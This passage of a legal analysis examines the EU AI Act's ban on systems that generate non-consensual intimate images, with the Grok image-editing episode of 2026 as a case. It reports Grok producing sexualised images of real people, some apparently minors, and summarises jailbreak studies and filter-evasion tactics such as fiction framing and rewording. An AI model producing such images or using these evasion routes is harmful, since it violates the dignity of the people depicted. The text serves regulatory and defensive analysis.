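Ignored complaints are weaker evidence of purpose than they may seem, because a provider might ignore them out of laziness, a lack of staff or unwillingness to spend money, as well as out of a wish for the abuse to continue. The record companies in *Cox* lost even though they had messages in which Cox employees seemed to put subscription income ahead of acting on the notices. In the EU, unanswered complaints are more useful in a second-tier case, where the authority needs to show poor safeguards but not a prohibited purpose.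 They would matter more in the first tier if, for example, someone at the company had written in an internal message that it should leave a flaw alone because customers were paying for it.

The table applies the rules to the nudifying app and the unfiltered image editor. The American rules and the Budapest Convention do not cover fake nudes, so those rows show the likely result under a similar rule for image generators.

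| Rule | Nudifying app | Unfiltered image editor |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial lawful use (*Sony*) | Lawful if it has a substantial use among consenting adults | Lawful |
| Inducement (*Grokster*) | Unlawful because of its advertisements | Lawful |
| Section 1201 | Unlawful because of its design and marketing | Probably lawful |
| Budapest Convention | Unlawful if the provider intends criminal use | Lawful |
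| UK section 99 | Unlawful unless the provider took all reasonable steps | Unclear |
| EU first tier | Unlawful | Lawful, but the second tier may apply |

The UK entry for the editor is unclear because its provider never mentions nudity, but the editor undresses people in images whenever a user asks. A reasonable person might consider it an ordinary editor with a serious flaw. After months of publicity about the flaw, the same person might conclude that the provider was supplying the editor partly for creating nude images.

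### Three harder cases

Suppose the nudifying app's provider drops the slogan and makes customers tick a box to confirm that the person in the photograph agrees. The provider now says the app is only for consensual pictures, which the EU ban allows.

The box records only the customer's claim that the person shown consented. Under recital 12, that person's consent must be explicit, informed and freely given. The recital's passage on collecting consent reliably is confusing because it refers to systems intended for material "falling under this prohibition", and the first tier bans those systems regardless of safeguards. The passage makes sense only if read as covering tools for consensual intimate images of real people.

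A more reliable app could contact the person in the photograph, use a live picture to check that the right person is replying, and show them what the customer wants to make. It would record their answer and refuse to make the image without their consent. Even then, a violent partner could force someone to agree, and the provider would have to store sensitive information about people's faces. The app would also need to reject pictures of children, whose consent would make no difference.

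A tick-box that does nothing to stop customers from using other people's photographs would probably not protect the provider from liability. The authority could argue that the app's purpose had stayed the same, particularly if the provider knew that customers ticked the box regardless. If that argument failed, the second tier would still apply, and a tick-box would be a very poor safeguard. Under section 99 in the UK, the provider would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps, which would be difficult when better checks were available.

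Suppose a website makes pornography of invented people, which the EU ban allows, but also lets customers upload a photograph, supposedly to set the pose or lighting. A generator that only needs a pose can discard the face, so the provider will have trouble explaining why the finished picture keeps it. A menu option such as "use her face" would be even stronger evidence of intent.

The provider might reply that customers upload pictures of themselves, which is a lawful purpose and might be enough under the *Sony* test if the market for it was substantial. This reply would be more convincing if the site checked that the customer was the person in the photograph. Without such a check or a clear statement of purpose, an EU authority might find the second tier easier to prove. In the UK, the upload function could bring the site under section 99, which covers images of a person, and the provider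 would then need to show that it took all reasonable steps.

**A tool renamed after the ban.** On 2 December, the owner of a nudifying app renames it an "AI art studio" and removes every reference to nudity, but changes nothing else. Old subscriptions still work, and the old web address leads to the new site. The earlier advertisements did not breach the ban, which was not yet in force, but they are still evidence of what the owner built the app to do. If the software is the same, customers brought over from the old app already know what it is for. The companies in *Grokster* likewise advertised to people who had used earlier infringing services.

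The old advertisements would be much weaker evidence of intent if the owner had removed the undressing function, added filters and looked for different customers. Otherwise an owner could never make a prohibited product lawful, and would have less reason to try.

### Whether disclaimers can hide intent

The main objection to a test based on purpose is that the provider writes much of the evidence. A provider can add a line such as "for consenting adults only" without changing how the app works. Article 3(12) seems especially open to this tactic because it defines intended purpose by what the provider says. Careful operators could avoid the first tier by removing incriminating words, so it would catch only those who were careless or unusually honest.

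The usual reply is that a court or regulator can infer purpose from a system's design. An app that turns any uploaded portrait into a nude has a fairly obvious purpose, whatever is in its terms of service. An authority can compare a disclaimer with the app's buttons, hidden instructions, prices and treatment of users who ignore the disclaimer. Section 99 makes this inference easier because its test is what a reasonable person would conclude, regardless of what the defendant admits.

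The need to attract customers also makes a tool's purpose harder to hide. Someone who sells a nudifying app has to let potential customers know that it undresses people, and investigators can often find the same messages. The seller can advertise through private chat groups or paid promoters, but that may reach fewer people and also leaves records. Advertising is less likely to expose the purpose of tools for making CSAM, because offenders can share them in closed forums without any. For those tools, the best evidence may be the file's name, its sample images and the data used to make it.

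Design has limits as evidence of intent, because the filtered image editor, the unfiltered one and the nudifying app may all use the same underlying model. If a regulator inferred a prohibited purpose from a system's ability to make a fake nude, the first tier would cover all three, and the provider of the filtered editor would get no credit for its filters. Recital 14 (EUR-Lex) defends the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business partly because providers without a prohibited purpose need only take reasonable and adequate measures. A regulator should therefore infer intent from features that make sense mainly for prohibited output, such as an undress button, rather than from a general ability to generate images of bodies.

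Someone could still build an app with a plain text box, no suggestive buttons and no advertising beyond the words "edit any photo", while privately expecting most of its income to come from fake nudes. The authority probably couldn't catch that app under the first tier unless an employee disclosed this expectation or investigators found messages that showed it. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the second tier, where the owner's motives don't matter.

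## When prohibited output counts as foreseeable and reproducible

The second tier of the EU ban can cover a provider whose system has a lawful purpose, but only if the regulator shows that prohibited material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" (EUR-Lex). The AI Act does not define "reproducible" or "significant technical modification", and no court has interpreted either term.

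The outcome must also result from the system's own design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. If someone generates a picture of a colleague in a swimsuit and then removes the swimsuit in a separate program, the image generator did not produce the nude image.

### What the wording excludes

"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard that depends on what a competent provider would have expected, even if the actual provider's staff never thought about it. Few providers could call fake nudes unforeseeable, since the first app for making them appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

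The word "reasonably" excludes results that only an expert could obtain. If a specialist spends months studying the filtered image editor and finds a way past its checks that nobody else would have guessed, the provider could fairly say it had no reason to expect this. But if the specialist publishes the method and anyone can copy it, the same output becomes foreseeable. A provider also cannot dismiss a jailbreak just because a chatbot wrote it, since the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers interaction with other AI systems as well as human behaviour.

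"Reproducible" must refer to the same kind of output rather than an identical picture, because image models start from random noise and normally give a different picture each time. The requirement excludes freak results. For example, if a user asks the filtered editor to brighten a beach photograph and gets back a nude, and neither the user nor the provider's engineers can make it happen again in a thousand tries, that output is not reproducible.

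How often a method has to work is less clear. One that succeeds once in eight tries seems reproducible, because anyone who follows it will probably succeed before long. One that succeeds once in a million tries is harder to classify. No individual could rely on it, but a service that handles a billion such requests would produce about a thousand prohibited pictures. The better test is probably whether a person who wants the output can get it with realistic effort. Otherwise, prohibited output from a very large service could count as reproducible just because of the service's size.

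The last part of the phrase excludes retrained models. If someone fine-tunes an editor's model on nude photographs, the altered model's capabilities do not show that the original system met the test. A prompt does not modify the model. Under Recital 12, providers should allow for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which confirms that jailbreaks count. Choosing a setting that the provider offers should not count as modification either. For example, developers using OpenAI's image models can select a much more permissive moderation level than the default.

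Some changes are harder to classify as significant or not. A user might delete the line of code that switches on a downloaded program's filter, or install a ready-made add-on. Either could take only a few minutes but completely alter what the system produces. The regulation does not say whether "significant" refers to the effort or the effect, a question that matters most for open-weight models. Effort fits better with the rest of the test, which is about what users can be expected to do.

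A regulator also has to decide whether to judge foreseeability with the system's filters on or off. If the filters count at this stage, a provider with excellent filters could argue that prohibited output is not foreseeable, which would leave little reason to assess the safeguards separately. It makes more sense to ask first what the system would do in foreseeable use without filters, and then whether the safeguards are good enough.

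On that reading, both the unfiltered and the filtered image editor meet the test. The filtered editor would probably meet it even with its filters on, since its provider knows that a new jailbreak turns up every few weeks. The foreseeability test covers nearly every capable photo editor, so the safeguards requirement has to separate good providers from bad ones. The foreseeability test still excludes systems that can't realistically produce prohibited material, such as a generator trained only to draw furniture.

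### When someone else's crime is no excuse

Courts have dealt with foreseeability in negligence cases for much longer. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside an English ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, because a reasonable person could disregard such a small risk even though it was foreseeable. The EU test also requires more than foreseeability, but leaves much of the weighing of risks and precautions to the assessment of safeguards.

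A provider may also argue that the user, not the company, committed the wrong. Courts often accept this argument in negligence cases. If a careless person merely gives a criminal an opportunity, the crime may relieve the careless person of liability for the harm.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1965, sets out the main exceptions. Under section 448, a crime does not break the chain of causation if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that someone was likely to take the opportunity to commit it. Under section 449, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct negligent. The duty would be pointless if defendants were excused whenever the danger they should have guarded against came about.

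In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator who was alone in a customer's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator was liable for the loss because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

The result was different in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), where intruders set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The owners had not known that people were breaking in and lighting fires there, and had no particular reason to expect it. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable.

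The unfiltered image editor is closer to the unlocked house. One of the main reasons to filter an image editor is that some users will try to undress people in photos, so it would be odd to excuse the provider because a user did exactly that. But section 449 applies only if the provider was negligent. A knife manufacturer can foresee stabbings, yet selling a kitchen knife is not negligent, partly because nobody can make a useful knife that won't cut people. Providers of hosted image editors can block many harmful requests and still have a useful product.

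The EU ban sets the obligation by statute, which avoids some of the arguments about duty. The regulator also doesn't have to find a victim or prove that the system caused a particular injury. Duty and causation become issues again when a victim sues for compensation.

### Grok at New Year 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, which users of X have been able to prompt in public conversations since December 2024. In late December 2025, xAI added image editing. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request to change it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

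This removed several practical obstacles to abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that someone who wanted a fake sexual image used to need a suitable tool and a photograph of the victim, and had to generate the picture in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already there, and a single public request both made the image and published it.

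A warning came in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge tried the "spicy" setting of xAI's video generator. It produced a topless video of the singer Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity. Seck and Maier point out that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the risks of important new features before launching them. They argue that the flood of images makes it very likely that X did not carry out a good-faith assessment. X may have assessed the risk honestly and underestimated it, but testing a few plain requests to undress people would have made the risk hard to miss.

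AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images from the week of 25 December to 1 January, along with 50,000 user requests. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, though age estimates from pictures are unreliable and some of those images may not have been sexual.

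The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok had produced. Its definition of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear, so the estimate is not a count of images that the EU ban would cover.

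xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). X then announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to paying and non-paying users in every country. Grok would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing wherever such images were illegal.

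These changes had some effect. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But users could still make far more explicit pictures on Grok's own website and app.

Reuters then tested Grok with photographs nine of its reporters had taken of themselves. The reporters told Grok that the people shown had not consented or were especially vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, according to Android Headlines' *grok ai produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The drop may have been due to chance. Reuters also gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same prompts, and all three refused, according to the Reuters report on LexisNexis. Those refusals suggest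 xAI's competitors had anticipated such requests.

Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In roughly 50,000 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely sexualised images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the roughly 50,000. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the figure to 2.94%.

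These percentages measure how common the abuse was among all public image conversations, not how often Grok obeyed a sexual request, because most of the 50,000 conversations contained no such request. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share exceeded 6%. About a fifth of the users involved, 170 repeat requesters, accounted for 56.2% of the cases. Many requests simply asked for a different outfit or less clothing. About 23% of the people targeted seemed to be private individuals, though the researchers had trouble telling them apart from little-known online personalities.

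IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still available on Grok. In July, the security company Mindgard showed Axios a simple prompt that got sexual and violent images from Grok without explicitly asking for them. Grok refused when Axios tried repeatedly, but the researchers said persistence could eventually work (Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026)). By October, Grok refused a plain request from the Guardian to remove a woman's dress, but offered a "less explicit version", such as underwear or a partial reveal (SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026)).

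If the EU ban had applied at New Year, sexualised images would clearly have been a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of Grok's design, because users needed no technical skill and the requests worked repeatedly. It would have been harder to determine how many of the images were prohibited. The ban does not cover bikini pictures, so the number of sexualised images alone would not have proved a breach, and a regulator would have needed examples that met the legal definitions.

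Within weeks, European authorities opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and data protection law. The Commission's Digital Services Act case, opened in January 2026, concerns the risks of manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. The AI Act ban applies only from 2 December, so it doesn't cover what X and xAI did at New Year. A regulator could still use evidence from that period to help show that later output of the same kind was foreseeable.

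### How often leading systems fail

A system that refuses plain requests may still produce prohibited output when jailbroken. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for a range of harmful requests in every AI system it tested, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. A provider therefore can't credibly claim that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable, though a particular one may be.

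An often-repeated range of about 3% to 13% for leading image generators comes from Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*. The researchers, from the company White Circle, used a language model without the usual refusals to write prompts. Their program kept and varied the strategies that worked best, then reused the five most successful against each system in a final round limited to 1,500 images, or about 500 prompts.

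Each prompt produced three images and counted as a success if human reviewers found that at least one was an explicit violation. The success rates were 3.27% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 9.47% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 13.33% for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three, which dates from 2023. In the earlier search phase, when the program was still looking for good strategies, the rates were 1.5% to 5.7%. The rate for a fourth system, Leonardo.ai, was 40.1% in that phase.

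These figures are for a skilled attacker with automated tools, so they are probably much too high for an ordinary user. The tests also covered female nudity in images generated from text, not edited photographs of real people, and a nude image of an invented adult is not prohibited. The rates are evidence that filters can fail, but not an estimate of how often these systems break the EU ban.

How researchers judge the images can greatly change the measured success rate. For DALL·E 3, an automated judge counted 24.44% of prompts as successful, almost twice the rate that humans confirmed. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested earlier attack methods, for which the inventors had reported success rates of up to about 30%. Those rates fell to near zero under the stricter evaluation, though the researchers may not have reproduced every method perfectly.

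*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) gives very different figures from other tests. Google's Nano Banana Pro responded safely to 60% of prompts from a standard set and 54% of prompts designed to get past its safeguards. For ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, the figures were 48% and 20%. These tests covered several kinds of harmful image, so the results can't be compared directly with the nudity rates.

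Plain requests are better evidence of foreseeability than elaborate attacks, because any user might think of them. In July 2026, AI Forensics and WIRED tested nine popular image editors on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with a single plain request and no attempt to evade safeguards. Seven turned a photograph of a clothed woman into an explicit picture, according to jitendra.co's *Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds*. Their makers advertised them as general-purpose editors.

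### What repeated attempts add

The table uses the rounded rates from Kharlapenko and colleagues to calculate the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt.

| System | One attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9% | 38% | 85% | Over 99% |
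| DALL·E 3 | 13% | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |

An attempt here means one prompt and three images, so 20 attempts would produce up to 60 images. If the three images were independent, a rate of 13% per prompt would mean about 4.5% per image, and a rate of 3% would mean about 1%. A regulator who compares published rates has to check whether each researcher counted prompts or images.

Assuming independence can make these figures too high or too low. If some prompts work better than others and a user keeps repeating the same one, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance of success. In the extreme case, a filter may treat the same words the same way every time, so that 13% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 20 times then has a 13% chance of success, not 94%.

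However, a person who changes tactics after each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. The program's success rate against DALL·E 3 rose from 5.16% during the search to 13.33% once it concentrated on its best strategies. Users can also share a prompt that works, so the next person may need only one attempt.

Providers can reduce a user's chance of success by closing accounts or fixing the weakness before the user finds it. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that prompts often stop working because providers block them. A success rate from a test that allows unlimited attempts may therefore overstate what a user can achieve on a service that monitors accounts.

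The number of attempts matters legally because it shows how much effort the output takes. A fake nude that most users could get within five tries is reproducible in any ordinary sense. If finding a working method takes thousands of automated prompts, the output is probably not foreseeable for typical users until someone publishes the method.

### Whether testing works against the tester

Providers need tests to find these weaknesses, but the results can also be used against them. Suppose the filtered editor's provider hires a team to attack it, and the team reports that 2% of attempts produce a fake nude. A regulator could later use the report to show that the provider knew about the risk. A competitor that never tested its editor would have no such report. If the law held companies liable only for risks they actually knew about, it would reward the competitor for not testing.

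The objective standard removes much of that advantage. The provider of the untested editor is responsible for what it should have foreseen, and after the Grok episode it could hardly claim that fake nudes were unexpected. A test report adds little to the evidence that fake nudes were foreseeable, but it may matter a great deal for an unusual weakness that an outsider would not have guessed.

Testing also helps a provider defend itself. Under Recital 12, preventive measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider would probably struggle to show this without testing. A record that it found a flaw, fixed it and tested again would be much better evidence than a stated commitment to safety.

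Still, a provider that knows about a problem and does nothing can be in a worse position. National authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, and in a criminal case a warning from the company's own testers could be evidence of recklessness. Under the EU ban, even a company with little money to fix problems would be unwise to avoid looking for them, because users and journalists can find the same flaws, and the provider must correct misuse that they report.

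Liability may most strongly discourage providers from publishing test results. A provider that reports a 2% failure rate gives regulators and victims' lawyers a number to quote, while a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer to the public. Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the research on filtering training data, wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic attackers and share the results, according to the research centre CISPA. Regulators could make that easier by treating a published failure rate as a reason to examine what the provider did next, and by requesting test results first from companies that publish none.

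## What makes safeguards reasonable and adequate

Nearly every capable image editor can produce prohibited material in foreseeable use, so most second-tier cases will depend on the provider's safeguards. Article 5(1a), which Jarovsky reproduces, requires "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These safeguards must reliably prevent prohibited output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or someone reports. The article names no measures. Recital 12, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists some that safeguards "could include", so a provider may leave some out or use others.

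### The measures on the list

Data cleaning means removing abuse images, and perhaps all sexual images, before training. The developer has to pay for screening the whole collection. Creţu and colleagues found that cleaning can make a model worse at lawful subjects and still leave it able to combine the concepts that remain. A company that builds an editor on someone else's finished model can't clean the data, though it can choose a model whose developer did.

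Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. It suits chatbots, in which a language model reads the request before an image model draws anything. The developer needs many examples of requests to refuse and of similar requests to accept. Otherwise the model may refuse a nurse's request for a diagram of a breast examination. Users get round refusals by rewording a request or presenting it as fiction.

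The recital also mentions "safe prompt design", which probably means instructions that the provider adds to every request, such as to keep real people clothed. These cost almost nothing but are weak, because the user's prompt can override them.

A prompt filter checks the request, including any uploaded photograph, before the system makes a picture. It is fairly cheap to run because the system doesn't generate the pictures it blocks. Köver notes that users can get around such filters even at OpenAI and Google. Filters miss some requests that use slang or less common languages, and some harmful requests contain no sexual words.

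An output filter examines the finished picture, so it can catch prohibited material however the user worded the request. The provider has to pay for checking every picture, including the harmless majority, and users wait a little longer. The filter's main weakness is that a picture doesn't show whether the woman in it consented or even exists, and her age may be unclear.

A photo editor has the original photograph, so its filter can block any result that exposes more of the body than the original did. That test is close to the distinction in paragraph 1b between permitted and prohibited edits. However, such a filter would also stop adults from making nude pictures of themselves, which is lawful.

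Usage restrictions range from a sentence in the terms of use to the removal of a function. A clause that forbids fake nudes takes almost no effort to add and probably deters few people. According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems would not let a provider keep its system out of the high-risk category with a blanket clause if its own documentation or marketing makes the high-risk use feasible and foreseeable.

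Restrictions within the product are more effective. A provider can limit how many images a new account can make, or let users edit only the background of a photograph that shows a person. The provider may lose customers, and some users will get around the image limit by opening more accounts.

Abuse detection looks for patterns across many requests, such as one account uploading portraits of 30 women and asking to see each of them undressed. Recital 12 suggests this for providers that keep effective control of a system, for example by running it on a website, as long as they comply with privacy law. The provider needs staff to review suspicious accounts and has to keep records about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If the provider makes a mistake, an innocent customer may lose an account or face a police investigation. A pattern also emerges only after several attempts, and one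 of them may already have succeeded.

Notice and action means that victims and others can report misuse and the provider responds, which can deal with material that every filter missed. But Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for relying on victims to find and report the material after the harm has happened. A woman whose colleague keeps a fake nude of her on his phone may never learn of it. Reports don't always work either. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes nudifying tools that reappeared soon after platforms deleted them, and platforms that did not respond to reports.

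Since every measure misses something, providers usually combine several. Suppose a prompt filter misses 10% of prohibited requests and an output filter misses 10% of the resulting pictures. Only 1% get past both if the filters' mistakes are unrelated, but up to 10% could if the same requests fool both. Two filters that rely on the same classifier may therefore add much less protection than a provider would expect from their separate scores. Paul, Weiss advises providers to prioritize filtering training data, classifying inputs and outputs, and moderating content.

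### What the law requires of the measures

Under Recital 12, safeguards should be reasonable for the specific AI system. They are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also take corrective measures if misuse still occurs.

Measures that are reasonable for a public photo editor may be excessive for a program that a few dozen surgeons use to plan operations. Cost presumably matters too, because the cost of a precaution is normally part of deciding whether it is reasonable. Neither the article nor the recital mentions cost, whereas the AI Act's watermarking rule, Article 50(2), expressly refers to technical feasibility and "the costs of implementation". An authority could argue from this difference that lawmakers deliberately left cost out of the ban, though that argument seems weak.

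A provider can't justify an ineffective safeguard by saying that a better one costs too much, because measures have to be both reasonable and adequate. A start-up that can't afford a working filter may not offer an unfiltered image editor instead. It can leave out the risky function, such as editing photographs of people, until it can afford to make it safe.

The state of the art may be ahead of what most companies do. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Under the same approach, the provider of an editor with poor filters could not defend itself by showing that its competitors' filters were equally poor.

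A method that appeared in a research paper last month is probably not yet state of the art, because nobody knows how well it works in a product with millions of users. But a filter that was adequate at launch can become inadequate as better ones are released, so providers have to keep their safeguards up to date.

A small test gives a provider little evidence that a safeguard works. If 300 randomly chosen attempts to bypass it all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attempt tested.

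Seck and Maier wanted lawmakers to make providers explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in enough detail for independent experts to check. Article 5(1a) does not require this. Authorities can request test results, but outside researchers will mostly depend on what providers choose to publish.

A provider has a duty to correct misuse it notices itself as well as misuse others report. Deleting a picture is not enough if the method that produced it still works. Blocking the exact words of a jailbreak does little good if users can get around the block by changing one word. xAI's first fix after the Grok episode was also incomplete, because it did not cover Grok's own website and app.

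The ban sets no deadline for correction. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British rules require the removal of such intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law has no fixed limit. Those rules apply to existing images. Repairing a filter may take longer, particularly if the provider must avoid blocking lawful requests, but a provider that runs its own service can usually switch off the affected function within hours. Under Recital 12, whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system.

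### "Reliably prevent" or "sufficiently reduce"

Article 5(1a) requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" prohibited output, while Recital 12 accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference could decide a case. Suppose an image editor would produce a fake nude for 80% of plain requests without filters, but does so for only 8% with them. The provider has reduced the likelihood by 90%, yet someone who makes five independent attempts still has about a 34% chance of success.

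Unlike the article, the recital is not binding. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital cannot justify a departure from the wording of the law. A provider therefore can't rely on the recital's phrase "sufficiently reduce" to avoid a stricter requirement in the article. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, so they could use this one to interpret "reliably."

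"Reliably" can hardly mean "always", because no safeguard for a capable image generator works every time. The second tier would then ban almost all such generators, which lawmakers wanted to avoid. The word also can't mean just any noticeable improvement, because then it would add nothing.

In ordinary language, brakes are reliable if they work nearly every time in the conditions a driver can expect. By that standard, the editor that obeys 8% of plain requests is not reliable enough. An editor would probably be reliable enough if plain requests almost never succeeded and jailbreaks took skill to find and soon stopped working.

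Account controls can also make safeguards more reliable. Suppose a provider suspends users after three blocked requests. If its filter misses 8% of prohibited requests, a user would have about a 22% chance of getting one through before suspension. If the filter misses 0.5%, the chance would be about 1.5%. Users could weaken this protection by opening new accounts, so a regulator should examine how well the provider detects suspended users who return.

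Recital 12 also requires prevention or sufficient reduction "in each specific case". The phrase is vague, but it probably means that a good average doesn't excuse a serious gap. For example, an image editor might block 99% of English requests for fake nudes but only 60% of Finnish ones. If few users wrote in Finnish, the average would still be close to 99%, but women in Finland would have much less protection.

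### Who is responsible for a jailbreak

While the law was still in draft, two policy specialists at AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, argued that providers with adequate safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard.
2. Because liability brings penalties, the law should not hold a provider liable for every conceivable use of its product.
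3. A provider has done enough if it has adequate safeguards and corrects misuse.
4. Whoever defeats the safeguards and misuses the system should be responsible for the result.

Safeguards can fail, which is a good reason not to demand perfection but doesn't excuse every failure. For example, a lock manufacturer can't promise that no burglar will open its locks, but it should stop selling a lock that opens with a paper clip.

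The second tier makes providers liable only for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can include jailbreaks. Holding them liable for every conceivable use would be unfair.

The argument that a provider with adequate safeguards isn't responsible for a jailbreak is almost circular, because whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on which jailbreaks they should have stopped. An easy jailbreak may show that the provider's filters were inadequate, so the provider can't rule out responsibility by assuming they were adequate.

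The user's responsibility doesn't rule out the provider's either, since the third tier applies alongside the second. The ban does not cover private users, so complete immunity for the provider would sometimes leave nobody liable under the ban, though the user might still have committed a crime.

A common argument is that a known method of circumvention is foreseeable. Suppose someone finds a new jailbreak on 1 March and posts it on a forum on 3 March. A victim reports it to the provider on 5 March, but it still works a month later. If the safeguards were otherwise good, the provider was probably not at fault for prohibited pictures that users made with the jailbreak on 1 March, but it does not have that excuse for pictures they made in April, because it had been told about the jailbreak and had not blocked it.

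To decide whether a jailbreak was foreseeable, an authority should ask whether a competent provider would have anticipated that type of method. Every competent provider knows that somebody will eventually find a way past its filters, but if that general knowledge made each new method foreseeable, no safeguards could ever be adequate. A provider should, for example, anticipate a request that presents a fake nude as a scene from a film, because people have long used fiction to get round refusals.

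Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann might accept much of this reply. They oppose banning systems whose safeguards can be bypassed only with "considerable effort", which would still allow a ban on a system that fails against an easy trick. They also want safeguards to be as stringent as possible, with regular tests, continuous review and a way for users to report weaknesses. The final law is close to this position. It gives providers no general immunity for jailbreaks, but a provider that took all these steps would have a good defence in most cases.

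### Comparing cost with harm

Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later proposed a way to decide whether a precaution is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board. Under Hand's test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *PL*).

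The formula is American and does not bind European courts, which would be more likely to ask whether a measure is proportionate. But it is useful for judging when another safeguard is worth its cost. In this example, which uses invented figures, a provider is considering a filter and a further layer of checks that would catch some of the prohibited pictures the filter misses. Each prohibited picture causes €10,000 of harm.

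| | Filter | Further layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €2 million | €4 million |
| Harms prevented per year | 900 | 40 |
| Value of harms prevented | €9 million | €400,000 |
| Cost per harm prevented | About €2,200 | €100,000 |
| Does the formula require it? | Yes | No |

The provider has to assess each layer separately. Assessed together, the two layers would seem worthwhile because they would cost €6 million and prevent harm worth €9.4 million, even though almost all the benefit comes from the filter. A provider could also make this mistake in its own favour by combining a cheap, effective measure with a very expensive one and rejecting both as too costly.

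The further layer becomes worthwhile if the average harm exceeds €100,000, so the result depends heavily on how each harm is valued. The average could exceed that amount even if most pictures caused much less harm. For example, if one picture in ten caused €1 million of harm, perhaps by ending a career or leading to severe mental illness, and the rest caused €10,000 each, the average would be €109,000. Preventing 40 harms at that average would be worth about €4.4 million.

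### What the calculation leaves out

The harm to someone whose colleagues see a fake nude of them has no market price. A court might estimate it from past compensation awards, but those depend on what victims could prove and which of them could afford to sue. Recital 11 describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, and mentions the victim's dignity and autonomy. A victim could fairly object that her dignity matters no less when protecting it costs the provider €100,000.

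The formula also does not account for who pays and who suffers. In the example, the provider saves €4 million by leaving out the further layer, and 40 people, most of them probably women, suffer the harm. They gain nothing from the editor and never agreed to the risk. This is a good reason to apply a stricter standard than the formula. The reason is even stronger for CSAM, since few people would accept a company allowing some abuse images because preventing them is expensive.

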